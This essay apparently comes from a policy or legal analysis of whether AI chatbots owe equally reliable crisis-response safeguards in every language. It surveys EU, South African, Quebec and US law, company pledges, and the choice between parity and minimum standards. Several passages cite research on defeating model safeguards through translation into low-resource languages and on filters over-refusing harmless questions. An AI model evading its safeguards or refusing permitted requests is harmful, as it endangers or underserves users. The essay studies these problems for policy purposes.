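The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, binds companies that put AI on the EU market, wherever they are based. It has no general rule requiring a system to work equally well in every language, and its duties depend on what the system is for.

The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort emergency calls or decide who is eligible for public benefits. Their providers must examine their data for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause discrimination that EU law prohibits. EU law rarely prohibits companies from discriminating by language, so the reference to health and safety is more useful here. A system that underrates emergencies described in Hungarian endangers the callers' health, even if equality law does not prohibit the bias.

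These duties were due to start in August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on December 2027 for most stand-alone systems. The delay makes little difference to the hypothetical assistant, because a general-purpose chatbot does not usually become high-risk when suicidal people write to it.

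Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have also had to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks to, for example, public health, safety and fundamental rights. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

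Signatories of the code's safety chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, and the code mentions discriminatory bias as one possible source. The definition of systemic risk depends on scale, so weak crisis responses in dozens of languages might qualify, but weak responses in Basque alone probably would not.

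In 2024, *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* measured how easily people could defeat the safeguards of five leading models by translating requests into the EU's 24 official languages, and compared the results with how much data exists in each language. It recommended mandatory assessments of models' multilingual abilities and weaknesses, research into public opinion, and state support for multilingual AI.

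Mandatory assessments would give regulators figures that they now have to request or produce themselves. But an assessment that covered only attacks through translation would miss the problem in the hypothetical case, because a developer can defend a model well against bomb-making requests in Maltese without checking whether it detects despair in that language. The 24 official languages also exclude Catalan, which has more speakers than Danish.

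#### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms and search engines, has the same gap. Its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must report how many people moderate content in each official language of the member states, what linguistic expertise they have, and how accurate automated moderation is in each language. In practice, they report on the EU's official languages, so a company can comply without publishing anything about Catalan, Breton, Romani, or Russian in Latvia.

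The reporting has already been useful for the languages it covers. In May 2024 the European Commission asked X for information after comparing two of the company's reports. X had cut its moderation staff by almost 20% and reduced its coverage from 11 EU languages to seven. If X had been required to report only its total moderation staff, the Commission could have seen the job cuts but not the loss of languages.

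The DSA's rules on risk cover more languages than its rules on reporting. The largest services must assess systemic risks to fundamental rights, including the Charter's ban on discrimination, taking account of "specific regional or linguistic aspects", a phrase that isn't limited to official languages. They must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find, or face fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. A regulator could therefore criticise a platform that never considered Catalan, but the DSA doesn't require equal results in Catalan and Spanish.

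The DSA fits chatbots awkwardly because lawmakers wrote it for services that carry or find other people's content. The best basis for applying it to chatbots is their search features. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU, far above the threshold at which the Commission can designate a service. But a private conversation about suicide that involves no search would be a borderline case under these rules.

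#### Product liability

A user may have a better claim under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which has no provisions on equality. The directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It covers death and medically recognised psychological harm, and member states must apply it to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

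A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider, among other things, the specific needs of its intended users. A company that advertises an assistant in a minority language intends it for speakers of that language. Those speakers would not have to prove discrimination or compare themselves with anyone else to claim that the product is defective.

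Claimants would still have to show that the defect caused the injury, which is hard after a suicide. National law may also let the company argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence would be weak if a test of a few hundred messages could have revealed the defect and the company never ran one.

#### The Council of Europe's AI convention

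On 17 May 2024, the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers adopted a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it opened the treaty for signature that September. The signatories include the EU, Britain and the United States. The treaty needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, to enter into force. It was not yet in force by early 2026.

The treaty requires states to respect equality and the prohibition of discrimination throughout the life cycle of AI systems. It relies on existing law for the prohibited grounds and does not add language as one. It applies fully to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For other companies, each state may either apply the treaty's obligations or address the risks through "other appropriate measures".

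According to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe objected to this option in April 2024, before the treaty was adopted. It complained that the draft did not cover public and private actors equally, and called on states to recognise, when ratifying the treaty, that it applied fully to private actors. Regulators in a state that did so would have a clearer reason to examine the hypothetical company, but if a state chose other measures, the treaty might add little to its existing law. The Council of Europe (2026) has also tried a cooperative approach, signing an agreement with Microsoft to promote human rights in the age of AI.

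### South Africa and Quebec

South Africa's 1996 constitution meets all the conditions, while individual European laws meet only some of them. Section 9 prohibits unfair discrimination, direct or indirect, on grounds that include language, and it binds private persons as well as the state. Discrimination on a listed ground is presumed unfair unless the defendant shows that it was fair. The more detailed Equality Act of 2000 covers omissions as well as acts, and withholding a benefit as well as imposing a burden.

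Suppose the hypothetical company sells its assistant in South Africa, where it recognises 95% of suicidal messages in English and 75% in isiZulu. Nearly a quarter of South Africans speak isiZulu at home, and fewer than a tenth speak English, so the assistant performs worse in the more common home language. The larger number of isiZulu speakers would rule out some claims under minority treaties, but it doesn't matter under the Equality Act.

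An isiZulu speaker could take the test results to an equality court, where the company would have to defend them. The court would consider how the discrimination affects the complainant, whether it is systemic, whether the company had a legitimate purpose and less harmful means of achieving it, and whether it took reasonable steps to address the disadvantage. A company that had used the best available data and kept improving its filter would have a good argument on the last point. If the company lost, the court could award damages or order an audit of its practices. An audit might help users more, because it would show which other languages had the same problem.

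After apartheid, Pretoria charged residents of its formerly white suburbs for the electricity and water they used, but charged two black townships a flat rate because the houses there had no meters. A white resident alleged discrimination. In *City Council of Pretoria v. Walker* (1998), South Africa's Constitutional Court held that indirect discrimination does not require intent. It accepted the flat rate as temporary while the council installed meters, but found it unfair that the council sued only suburban residents over unpaid bills. By analogy, an AI company could probably defend a gap it was working to close, but not a choice to enforce its safety rules in only one language.

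Quebec's Charter of Human Rights and Freedoms, adopted in 1975, also lists language as a prohibited ground of discrimination and binds private companies in matters under provincial law. Like Article 2 of the Universal Declaration, its equality clause protects only the exercise of other rights. Those include life, personal security and, unusually, a right to assistance for anyone whose life is in danger. A user could argue that an AI assistant that detects such danger in French but misses it in Inuktitut impairs equal enjoyment of that right. The argument would be novel because the duty to assist was written with human helpers in mind.

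Canada's Supreme Court has been more willing than the UN Human Rights Committee to find language discrimination in a uniform rule. The Committee rejected the discrimination claim in *Ballantyne*. The court had earlier found, in *Ford v. Quebec* (1988), that Quebec's sign ban breached the equality clause of the province's own Charter, because French speakers could use their language on signs and everyone else could not. The same reasoning would undermine a developer's defence that it runs one filter for everyone.

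Claimants in Quebec still need evidence about the particular decision or product. In a 2015 case against the aircraft maker Bombardier, a pilot of Pakistani origin could not train at the company because the United States had refused him clearance. The Supreme Court of Canada found an expert report on American profiling in general insufficient because it did not connect this refusal to his origin. Test results for a different AI model would probably be insufficient too.

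Quebec also has a rule that comes close to requiring parity, though only for French. Under its Charter of the French Language, companies may offer software in other languages as long as any French version is available on terms at least as favourable and has technical characteristics that are "at least equivalent". The French version may have a higher price if it costs more to produce or distribute. Legislators wrote the rule for programs with separate language editions, and it is unclear whether a crisis filter counts as a technical characteristic. But the rule shows that a legislature can require equivalent software in a named language, and may do so to protect the main local language while leaving out smaller ones.

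### The United States

US federal law is much weaker, although several of the largest developers are American. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. It doesn't mention language, but in *Lau v. Nichols* (1974) the Supreme Court applied it to San Francisco's schools, which gave no extra help to about 1,800 pupils of Chinese ancestry who did not speak English. The court held that giving these pupils the same teachers and textbooks as everyone else did not amount to equal treatment.

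Later decisions took away much of the benefit. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), which concerned English-only driving tests in Alabama, the Supreme Court ruled that individuals cannot sue to enforce Title VI regulations against unintended discriminatory effects. Government agencies could still enforce them, but in December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its own. President Trump had already made English the official language in March 2025 and revoked an order on helping people with limited English use federal services. Title VI was never likely to cover a chatbot sold directly to consumers, though it might have covered a hospital that used federal money to deploy one.

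Some state laws go further. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act entitles people to full and equal services in all businesses regardless of their "primary language", and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in the state. But courts generally require proof of intentional discrimination, and the act explicitly does not in itself require businesses to provide services in languages other than English. A developer might therefore be liable if it switched off a working Spanish crisis filter to save money, but probably not if the filter was poor because of its training data.

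Colorado's AI Act of 2024 came closer to covering unintended gaps. As passed, its definition of "algorithmic discrimination" included unlawful differences in impact as well as in treatment, and listed limited proficiency in English as a ground. The Act was limited to AI used in important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and health care, so it would mostly not have covered a general chat assistant. The legislature postponed it before it took effect.

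### The laws side by side

The table gives the usual position under each law. Several of these positions depend on arguments that no court has tested in a case about an AI safeguard.

| Law | Names language? | Binds private firms? | Covers unintended unequal performance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Charter, Article 21 | Yes | Only in limited cases | Yes, in principle |
| EU Race Equality Directive | No, but language can indicate ethnic origin | Yes | Yes, unless justified |
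| EU AI Act | No | Yes | Partly, through checks for bias and systemic risk |
| EU Digital Services Act | For reporting and risk assessment | Yes, with the strictest rules for the largest services | Partly, as a risk to assess and reduce |
| EU Product Liability Directive | No | Yes | Yes, if a defect causes injury |
| Council of Europe AI convention | No | Each state chooses how | Depends on the state's measures |
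| South Africa's constitution and Equality Act | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless fair |
| Quebec's human rights Charter | Yes | Yes, in provincial matters | Yes, if it impairs another right |
| US Title VI | No, but courts have linked language to national origin | Only recipients of federal money | Hardly |
| California's Unruh Act | Yes | Yes | Generally no |

The two legal systems that best fit the claim cover only part of the world's users, and a judgment from either is of limited value if the developer has no assets there. The EU has far more power over the large developers because they want access to its market, but its equality law does not cover discrimination by language. A user in Brittany would currently have a stronger case arguing that the assistant was unsafe than arguing that it served Breton speakers less well.

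### Company documents that cite the Universal Declaration

Developers have also made voluntary commitments, some of which cite the Universal Declaration. Meta's 2021 corporate human rights policy commits the company to the UN Guiding Principles and cites the Declaration and both Covenants. Google says it is committed to respecting the rights in the Declaration. These are company-wide policies and do not specify how well a safeguard must work in a language such as Kiswahili.

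In May 2023, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, a list of training principles, several of them based on the Declaration. One principle, almost a paraphrase of Article 2, was to prefer the response that was least racist and sexist, and least discriminatory on grounds including language, religion, opinion, origin, property and birth. Anthropic also drew on other sources, such as Apple's terms of service, because the drafters of 1948 could not have foreseen problems such as online data privacy.

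The principle could do little about a safeguard gap because training applied it to pairs of responses to the same prompt. The model chose the response in each pair that better fitted a principle, and Anthropic then trained Claude on those choices. This could make Claude less likely to insult Telugu speakers, but the training didn't compare an answer in Telugu with the answer an English speaker would have received. A model could have chosen the less discriminatory response every time and still missed more suicidal messages in Telugu than in English.

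In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with a much longer document that explains in prose how Claude should think and behave. The new document omits the sentence modelled on Article 2. Claude should still weigh fairness, equality and the protection of vulnerable groups, among other values, and should not help a business discriminate illegally against its users. Claude should also point people to emergency services or give basic safety information when life is at risk, whatever the business's instructions.

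That instruction makes no exception for language, so a crisis response that works only in English falls short of what Anthropic wants. The constitution does discuss language in one example, in which a business has told Claude to answer in formal English and a user writes in French. Claude has to decide which language to reply in by judging whether the business cared about the formality or the English. The constitution sets no standard for how reliably Claude must recognise danger in each language. It describes how the model should behave, so Anthropic would have to make any promise about test results elsewhere.

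### The New Delhi commitments

The companies came closest to such a promise at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. On 19 February, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which contain two voluntary pledges. One is to publish anonymised statistics on how people use AI, and the other concerns "multilingual and contextual evaluations". Some accounts count four pledges because, as a transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026) shows, the minister announced two and then numbered parts of the second separately.

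*The Big Picture* (2026), by the business consultancy The Asia Group, lists eleven signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, and the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket. The minister called twelve leaders to the stage, so the list may be one short. The list does not include Mistral, xAI or DeepSeek.

ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make ‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’* (2026), a news agency report, gives the fullest account of the wording. The signatories "aspire" to improve performance for users across the world. They will evaluate multilingual capabilities on "a subset of languages and cultural contexts", but can choose which tools and benchmarks to use and which AI systems to test. They will also work with local organisations on evaluations for under-represented languages. India's technology ministry, quoted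 in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026), also emphasised collaboration on data sets and flexibility over methods.

Countries at the summit adopted a separate declaration that endorses broad principles such as wider access and trustworthy AI (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the United States and China both endorsed it and that it is not binding. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan it was a good sign that the companies had made any commitments, and that he hoped these would lead to binding international agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, complained that many dangers discussed informally at the summit, including those to children, were missing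 from the official outcome.

#### Follow-up

Companies are due to publish their usage statistics by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. ThePrint's account gives no deadline for the language evaluations. According to the Asia Group, companies should report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework, a voluntary questionnaire that grew out of G7 talks.

The Asia Group reports that Anthropic is developing locally relevant evaluations with three Indian organisations, Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, cited the commitments in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, a July 2026 brief that suggests dividing languages into tiers. The brief deals with weapons and cyberattacks, so it does not cover how well a chatbot responds to a Tamil speaker in crisis.

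Campaigners who had wanted such a pledge for years were pleased but wary. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) call it a massive step forward but warn that it could become a box-checking exercise. They cite Microsoft research showing that many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark. A health benchmark translated from English may also barely mention tuberculosis, which is far more common in India than in most Western countries.

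Bhatia and colleagues describe a better method, which Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project used for a test suite called Samiksha. The two organisations developed the suite with Indian community health workers, who knew what words people use about their health and how long an answer they want. The same approach would suit a test of crisis responses, because local counsellors are likely to know how people hint at suicide. Bhatia and colleagues also want companies to publish detailed results regularly and to let independent researchers test their models without facing legal threats. They object that existing access programmes let each company choose its own evaluators.

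#### What a pledge to evaluate leaves open

The hypothetical company could sign the New Delhi commitments, test its assistant, find that it recognises only 75% of suicidal messages in the minority language, and change nothing. It would still have kept its word, because it promised to measure performance and only aspired to improve it. It would also have kept its word if it served 50 languages and tested only ten.

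A company might not discover the problem, because the pledge covers "multilingual capabilities", which it could test with school exams or translation exercises. A model that scores as well in Marathi as in English on a mathematics test may still respond worse to a user who expresses despair in Marathi. The pledge also does not require companies to publish their results, so users might never learn what a company found.

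More recent pledges focus on other matters. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that six companies agreed in September 2026 to a plan centred on independent audits and internal controls, and that the United States will continue to rely on self-regulation. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that in December companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI signed ten principles for a "human-centred approach" to AI. Independent audits could help minority-language users if auditors tested each language separately.

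Consumer law can turn some voluntary promises into enforceable ones. Under the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices, a company that advertises that it follows a code of conduct and then breaks the code may be misleading consumers, provided the commitment is firm and verifiable. The New Delhi companies' hope of improving performance would fail that test. Their promise to evaluate a subset of languages might pass, but a company could keep that promise by testing only Hindi and French.

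The hypothetical company's own advertisements could cause it more trouble. If it told customers that its assistant was equally safe in both languages, a regulator could compare that claim with the assistant's recognition rates.

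## Equal results, a minimum floor or equal effort

Most laws and voluntary pledges leave open how well a safeguard has to work. If an AI developer does owe a duty to the people whose languages it protects less well, that duty could take at least four forms:

1. Parity of results: a safeguard has the same rate of under-protection and the same rate of over-refusal in every language the product serves, within a stated tolerance.
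2. A minimum floor: in every served language, both error rates stay within a stated limit. Some languages may do better than others.
3. Effort in proportion to risk: the company divides its safeguard budget between languages according to the harm it expects in each. That harm depends on how many people are in danger, how often the safeguard fails them and how severe the result is.
4. Disclosure or withdrawal: the company offers a language without a warning only if tests show that its safeguards reach a stated level. Otherwise it tells users, in their own language, what it has not shown, or it stops offering that language.

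A parity standard must allow some difference between languages because chance alone gives equally good safeguards different scores, as Sabadin and colleagues' simulation showed. If a company tested fifty languages with 400 cases each and the true error rate was 10% in all of them, the highest and lowest measured error rates would differ by nearly seven percentage points on average. If the company allowed a difference of only five points, it would usually fail the test even though its safeguards were equally good in every language.

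Effort is harder to define than results. Dividing money among languages in proportion to expected harm works better than spending the same amount per language or per user. Equal spending per language would neglect the languages in which most people are in danger. At $1 per user, a language with 50,000 users would get $50,000, half the price of a $100,000 test. Suppose 1,000 suicidal people a year write to the hypothetical assistant in the majority language and 100 in the minority language. If it recognizes 95% of the first group and 75% of the second, it misses 50 and 25 people. The minority language should then get a third of the crisis-response budget, although its speakers are only one in eleven of the people at risk. Its share would fall as its safeguards improved.

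Disclosing whether an assistant meets a stated level requires a standard of proof. Suppose the level is 70%, and the assistant recognises 75 of 100 test messages in the minority language. Its true recognition rate could plausibly be between 66% and 82%, so the company has not shown that the assistant reaches 70%. To be reasonably sure, the company would need the same 75% rate on about 400 messages.

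### Where the standards disagree

The table applies the four standards to five versions of the hypothetical assistant and lists the majority language's recognition rate first. The floor is 80%, and false alarms are assumed to be equally rare in both languages.

| Version of the assistant | Parity | Floor of 80% | Effort in proportion to risk | Disclosure or withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 75%, with a third of the budget for the minority language and a clear warning | Fails | Fails | Meets | Meets |
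| 75% and 75%, after the company weakened the majority-language filter to save money, with clear warnings | Meets | Fails | Fails | Meets |
| 99% and 85%, with nothing spent on the minority language but test results published | Fails | Meets | Fails | Meets |
| 95% and 95%, by luck, with no spending or tests in the minority language | Meets | Meets | Fails | Fails |
| 95%, with the minority-language version withdrawn | Meets | Meets | Meets | Meets |

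The third version protects minority-language users better than the first, but the first ranks higher under a standard based on effort. Effort is a reasonable measure of a company's conduct but a poor measure of its users' safety. The lucky company's users are safe today, but the company would not notice if the next update broke the minority-language filter.

Withdrawal satisfies every standard, because each covers only the languages that the product serves.

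### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers

In a July 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, suggests three tiers of languages for testing whether a model could help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or carry out an advanced cyberattack. Developers would build full testing capability for high-priority languages and basic capability for a second group. Low-resource languages would get "a minimum safety floor" and targeted research funding. Developers would choose the high-priority languages based on the number of speakers, the presence of dangerous groups, the resources available, and the variety of language families and scripts.

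The Forum's main reason is that no testing programme can cover more than 7,000 languages in full depth. Most existing safety benchmarks cover only 10 to 20. Few people have both the language fluency and the biology expertise that a test on biological weapons requires. The test questions may contain dangerous details, so every additional translator or translation service increases the risk of a leak. Export controls can also restrict who may see the questions.

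Some of these reasons do not apply to crisis response. Clinicians who speak a small language are also scarce, but test messages about suicide contain no weapons secrets, so a company can share them with far more people.

The Forum also ranks languages mainly by security risk. It wants tests of whether people can defeat a model's safeguards to cover a broader range of languages, because an attacker can use any language, even one with little ordinary use. A company following this approach might test carefully whether its model refuses bomb-making requests in a small language but never check whether it recognises despair in that language. The Forum does not say how high the floor should be, or what a company should do about a language that falls below it.

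Its advice on reporting would be useful for any kind of harm. It recommends publishing results by language, and by dialect or script where relevant, instead of a single overall score. It also recommends testing the model and the finished product separately, so a developer can tell whether the model or a filter failed.

### More harmful and less useful answers

Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* that speakers of low-resource languages get an assistant that is both less safe and less helpful. In the tests they cite, the share of harmful answers rose from 1% in English to about 35% in low-resource languages, including 32% in Hausa and 38% in Igbo. The model nearly always followed instructions in English, but did so only about 80% of the time in low-resource languages. These results weaken a defence that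 a company might offer for poor safeguards in a small language, which is that its speakers at least get a more permissive assistant.

These figures come from tests of GPT-4 Shen and colleagues published in 2024, although the paper's opening attributes the behaviour to GPT-5. They are weak evidence about current models, some of which gave more unsafe answers in English when Zhang and colleagues tested them. Failing to follow an instruction is also different from refusing a harmless request. But the two problems can occur together, so a floor that covered only harmful answers would leave out much of what speakers lose.

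Lucas and colleagues also explain why equal effort may not produce equal results. During safety training, developers often use a reward model, which scores possible replies so that the main model learns to prefer the better ones. In tests, reward models picked the better of two replies 63 to 66% of the time in well-resourced languages but only 49 to 50% of the time in low-resource ones, which is no better than chance. The main model would learn very little from more training with such scores. Lucas and colleagues therefore want developers to build safety in at an earlier stage.

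The paper criticises the industry but does not demand strict parity. It proposes universal floors for harms that people recognise everywhere, such as instructions for weapons, with each community defining the harms specific to it. For each language, developers would publish how often people can defeat the safeguards, how often the model refuses harmless requests, and the gap with English. They would also have to disclose any missed threshold in the model's documentation. Lucas and colleagues would start with a sample of about 20 to 25 languages, including at least two from each of six levels of data availability. In practice, this combines a floor with disclosure, which is close to the Forum's position.

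### Objections to parity

#### Making the best language worse

Safety training can reduce harmful answers across languages and still widen the gap between them. According to results that Lucas and colleagues reproduce, Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 77.4% of test prompts in well-resourced languages and 80.4% in low-resource ones before safety training, and to 35.6% and 57.0% afterwards. The gap grew from 3 percentage points to more than 21, so someone who cared only about parity would have to prefer the model without safety training.

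In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) use "levelling down" to mean achieving equality by making a system worse for the people it serves best, without helping anyone else. They find that many standard methods for making AI fairer do this. If the hypothetical company cut recognition in the majority language from 95% to 75%, it would miss another 200 of every 1,000 suicidal users who speak that language, and minority-language users would be no safer.

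This can happen unintentionally. Lucas and colleagues tested 20 safety filters on standard American English and 50 other varieties of English. The filters averaged 82.8% accuracy on the standard variety and 67.1% on the others. Adding eight worked examples to the filters' instructions narrowed the gap from 15.7 points to 1.8, but accuracy on standard English fell to 67.7%, so the average for the other varieties must have been about 66%, slightly lower than before. Further training on the other varieties raised accuracy to 97.4% and almost closed the overall gap, though the filters still missed more harmful content in six of the varieties.

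Courts have sometimes accepted levelling down. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe *Cazares v. Barber*, in which an American student sued after her school kept her out of an honour society because of her pregnancy, marital status and living situation. She won, and the school district responded by cancelling the ceremony and leaving the society's programme. They also discuss *Heckler v. Mathews* (1984), in which the US Supreme Court accepted that a court can remedy unequal treatment by taking a benefit away from the favoured group.

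A defender of parity can reply that people who complain of discrimination almost always want the benefit themselves, not its abolition. A company that deliberately weakened a working crisis response would also breach its responsibility to respect the right to life of majority-language users, so the UN Guiding Principles already rule out achieving parity this way. But this reply adds a second rule to parity, against making anyone less safe. Mittelstadt and colleagues go further and recommend a floor, in the form of "minimum rate constraints" that require a system to reach a set level of performance for every group.

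Some losses to the better-served group do help someone else. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) separates pointless levelling down from losses that limited resources make unavoidable. For example, if a helpline has ten counsellors and retrains two to answer only minority-language calls, majority-language callers may wait longer. The longer wait could well be justified, because minority-language callers get help they previously lacked.

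#### Dropping small languages

Requiring parity could give companies a reason to drop a language. If a language brings in $200,000 a year and equal safeguards would cost $1 million, the cheapest way to comply is to stop offering it. A company might still keep the language to protect its reputation, or because a shared multilingual filter had made equal safeguards cheap. Equality law would rarely stop a company from withdrawing, because nobody has a general right to an assistant in their language.

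Whether withdrawing the assistant would harm users depends on what they would do without it. Suppose 40 of every 100 suicidal minority-language users would call a friend or a helpline if they had no assistant. Suppose also that when they have one, all 100 confide in it and seek help only if it prompts them. It recognises 75 of them as suicidal and urges them to seek help. If all 75 follow its advice, withdrawing it means 35 fewer people get help. If only half do, about 38 get help, so users would be slightly better off without it.

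This comparison also suggests setting the floor on the principle that an assistant should not leave people in danger worse off than they would be with no assistant. To match the 40 who would have found help on their own, the assistant has to recognise at least 80 of the 100 if only half of users follow its advice, but only 40 if everyone does. To defend a particular floor, a company would therefore need to know how often the assistant offers a helpline and what users do afterwards.

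After a company withdraws from a language and deletes its advertisements and menus in it, the model may also still answer people who write in that language. Other users may move to products with weaker safeguards, and Lucas and colleagues warn that people do this when an assistant wrongly refuses them. A regulator could reduce both problems by letting companies close gaps in stages, and by requiring a company that leaves a language to keep its crisis response running as long as the model still answers in that language.

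#### Silencing more speakers

A company required to catch the same share of suicidal messages in both languages could make its minority-language filter more sensitive. Without better data, the filter would also flag many more harmless messages. For example, it might have to flag 12% of harmless messages to catch 95% of suicidal ones, while the majority-language filter could catch the same share by flagging only 1%.

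The harm from wrongly flagging a question depends on how the assistant responds. If it answers the question and adds a helpline number, most users will just be puzzled. If it refuses, they lose access to information, and existing filters already make this mistake more often in some languages. Lucas and colleagues give the example of a Javanese-speaking student who asks about the mass killings in Indonesia in 1965 and 1966 and gets a refusal, while an English speaker gets an informative answer. They also cite Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors civil liberties, which counted at least 22 countries that require automated moderation to remove disfavoured speech. A government in such a country might welcome a filter that blocked too much in a minority's language.

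Parity in the full sense covers over-refusal as well as under-protection. The company cannot achieve it by moving the filter's threshold, because that cannot equalise both error rates, so it would need a better filter. This answers the objection but makes parity more expensive, and it may be impossible for now in a language with little data.

Until a better filter exists, the company has to choose which inequality to accept. Extra false alarms are much easier to justify when the filter responds by adding one line than when it blocks political questions.

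#### Seven thousand languages

At 133 hours per language, a basic test of crisis response in all 7,000 languages would take about 930,000 hours, or a year's work for more than 550 people. The largest developers could afford that, but for most of the languages they would struggle to find clinicians who speak them.

However, no assistant is sold in 7,000 languages. Lucas and colleagues cite an estimate that current AI technology focuses on 2 to 3% of the world's languages, or roughly 140 to 210. The same test in 200 languages would take about 16 people a year. Testing would therefore be feasible under a duty limited to the languages a developer serves.

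The limit creates a loophole, because a company could claim to serve only a few languages while millions of people used its product in others. Developers do not usually list the languages their models support, so outsiders cannot easily check the claim. A company should at least have to publish such a list, and a regulator could add any language in which the company knows many people use the product.

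The objection is stronger against a requirement of equal results. A company can learn from a few hundred test messages that its assistant recognises 60% of suicidal messages in a language, but testing will not raise that figure. If little text exists in the language, the company may be unable to reach parity for years, however much it spends. A high minimum floor has the same weakness. Standards based on effort or disclosure avoid it, because a company can always spend a fair share of its budget and tell users the truth about its safeguards.

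#### Communities that refuse

Better safeguards require examples of how people write, and some communities may not want to provide them. *Ensuring Indigenous Peoples' rights in the age of AI* (2025), from the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA), warns that AI can lead to further appropriation of Indigenous culture and knowledge without consent. It calls for respect for data sovereignty, meaning a people's control over its own data. It also says AI could help document and revive endangered languages if Indigenous Peoples take an active part in developing the technology.

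Lucas and colleagues accept that communities have a right to refuse. They recommend tiered consent, so a community could, for instance, let researchers use its data but prohibit commercial products. They also want companies to share the benefits and give the community a continuing say. Their model is Te Hiku Media in New Zealand, where Māori communities kept control of their language data.

Consent is harder to apply to some kinds of data than to others. A study for the United Nations (2025) distinguishes data about Indigenous Peoples themselves from wider statistics that can be broken down to show them separately, and from data that concern them only indirectly. A collection of Māori expressions of grief is clearly the community's concern, but a company's failure rate for Māori describes the company's own product, and publishing it takes nothing from the community. A community that refused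 to supply training text would have little reason to object to a published failure rate.

Testing also needs far less material than training. A community organisation could write a few hundred test messages, run the test itself and give the company only the scores. The company would learn how badly its safeguards work without obtaining the messages.

If the community refuses even that, the company should tell users that it has not shown the assistant to be safe in their language, and should not advertise it there. It should not treat the refusal as permission to neglect individual speakers. A council or broadcaster can decide what happens to a shared archive, but it cannot waive a suicidal person's right to life. The company could still use measures that need no new data from the community, such as offering a helpline more readily.

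#### Helping a state to police a minority

For some minorities, software that cannot process their language offers some protection from censorship. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, found that commercial Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, worked poorly in China's minority languages. China has about 12 million Uyghurs and 6 million Tibetans in a population of 1.4 billion, so companies have little commercial reason to improve their models in these languages. *Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?* (2025) found that Chinese models sometimes could not identify Kazakh or Uyghur. Millions of people therefore post in languages that Chinese-language censorship systems cannot filter.

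The Chinese state is paying to change this. In 2023 the education ministry set up a national laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing that develops language models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. According to its website, the laboratory aims to build a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that can track topics and feelings online and give early warning. Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is partial, and much of it concerns what the laboratory and similar centres plan to build. But those plans are explicit, and the laboratory also intends to monitor these languages abroad.

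China's ethnic unity law gives officials more reason to use such systems. The law took effect on 1 July 2026. It extends to classrooms, neighbourhoods and homes (McCarthy, 2026, *China tells its ethnic minorities to integrate or face consequences*). Beijing says the law is meant to build a sense of "national community" (Wei, 2026, *Why China's ethnic unity law marks a shift towards assimilation*). It prohibits acts that "undermine ethnic unity or create ethnic division", terms that Amnesty International criticises as broad and undefined (2026, *China*). Chinese officials have confirmed that they consider parts of the law applicable outside China.

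ISHR's *UN experts warn new 'ethnic unity' law in China* (2026) reports that eight UN human rights experts raised concerns about the law in a letter to Beijing on 16 April 2026. Lopez and Ottinger (2026), in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, point out that none of these concerns mentioned AI and argue that enforcement on such a scale will depend on it. One article of the law promotes the digitalisation of minority languages, another requires companies to delete and report prohibited content, and a third directs local authorities to strengthen early warning of ethnic "risks and hazards".

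A safeguard that works in Uyghur could also help the authorities monitor Uyghur speakers, because both tasks require similar skills. To detect a suicidal message, a filter has to interpret hints, idiom and expressions of grief. If a woman writes that she cannot bear her brother's detention, a good filter will detect her despair, but an official might see the same message as an attack on ethnic unity. As long as the company cannot read Uyghur, it can truthfully tell the authorities that it has nothing to report.

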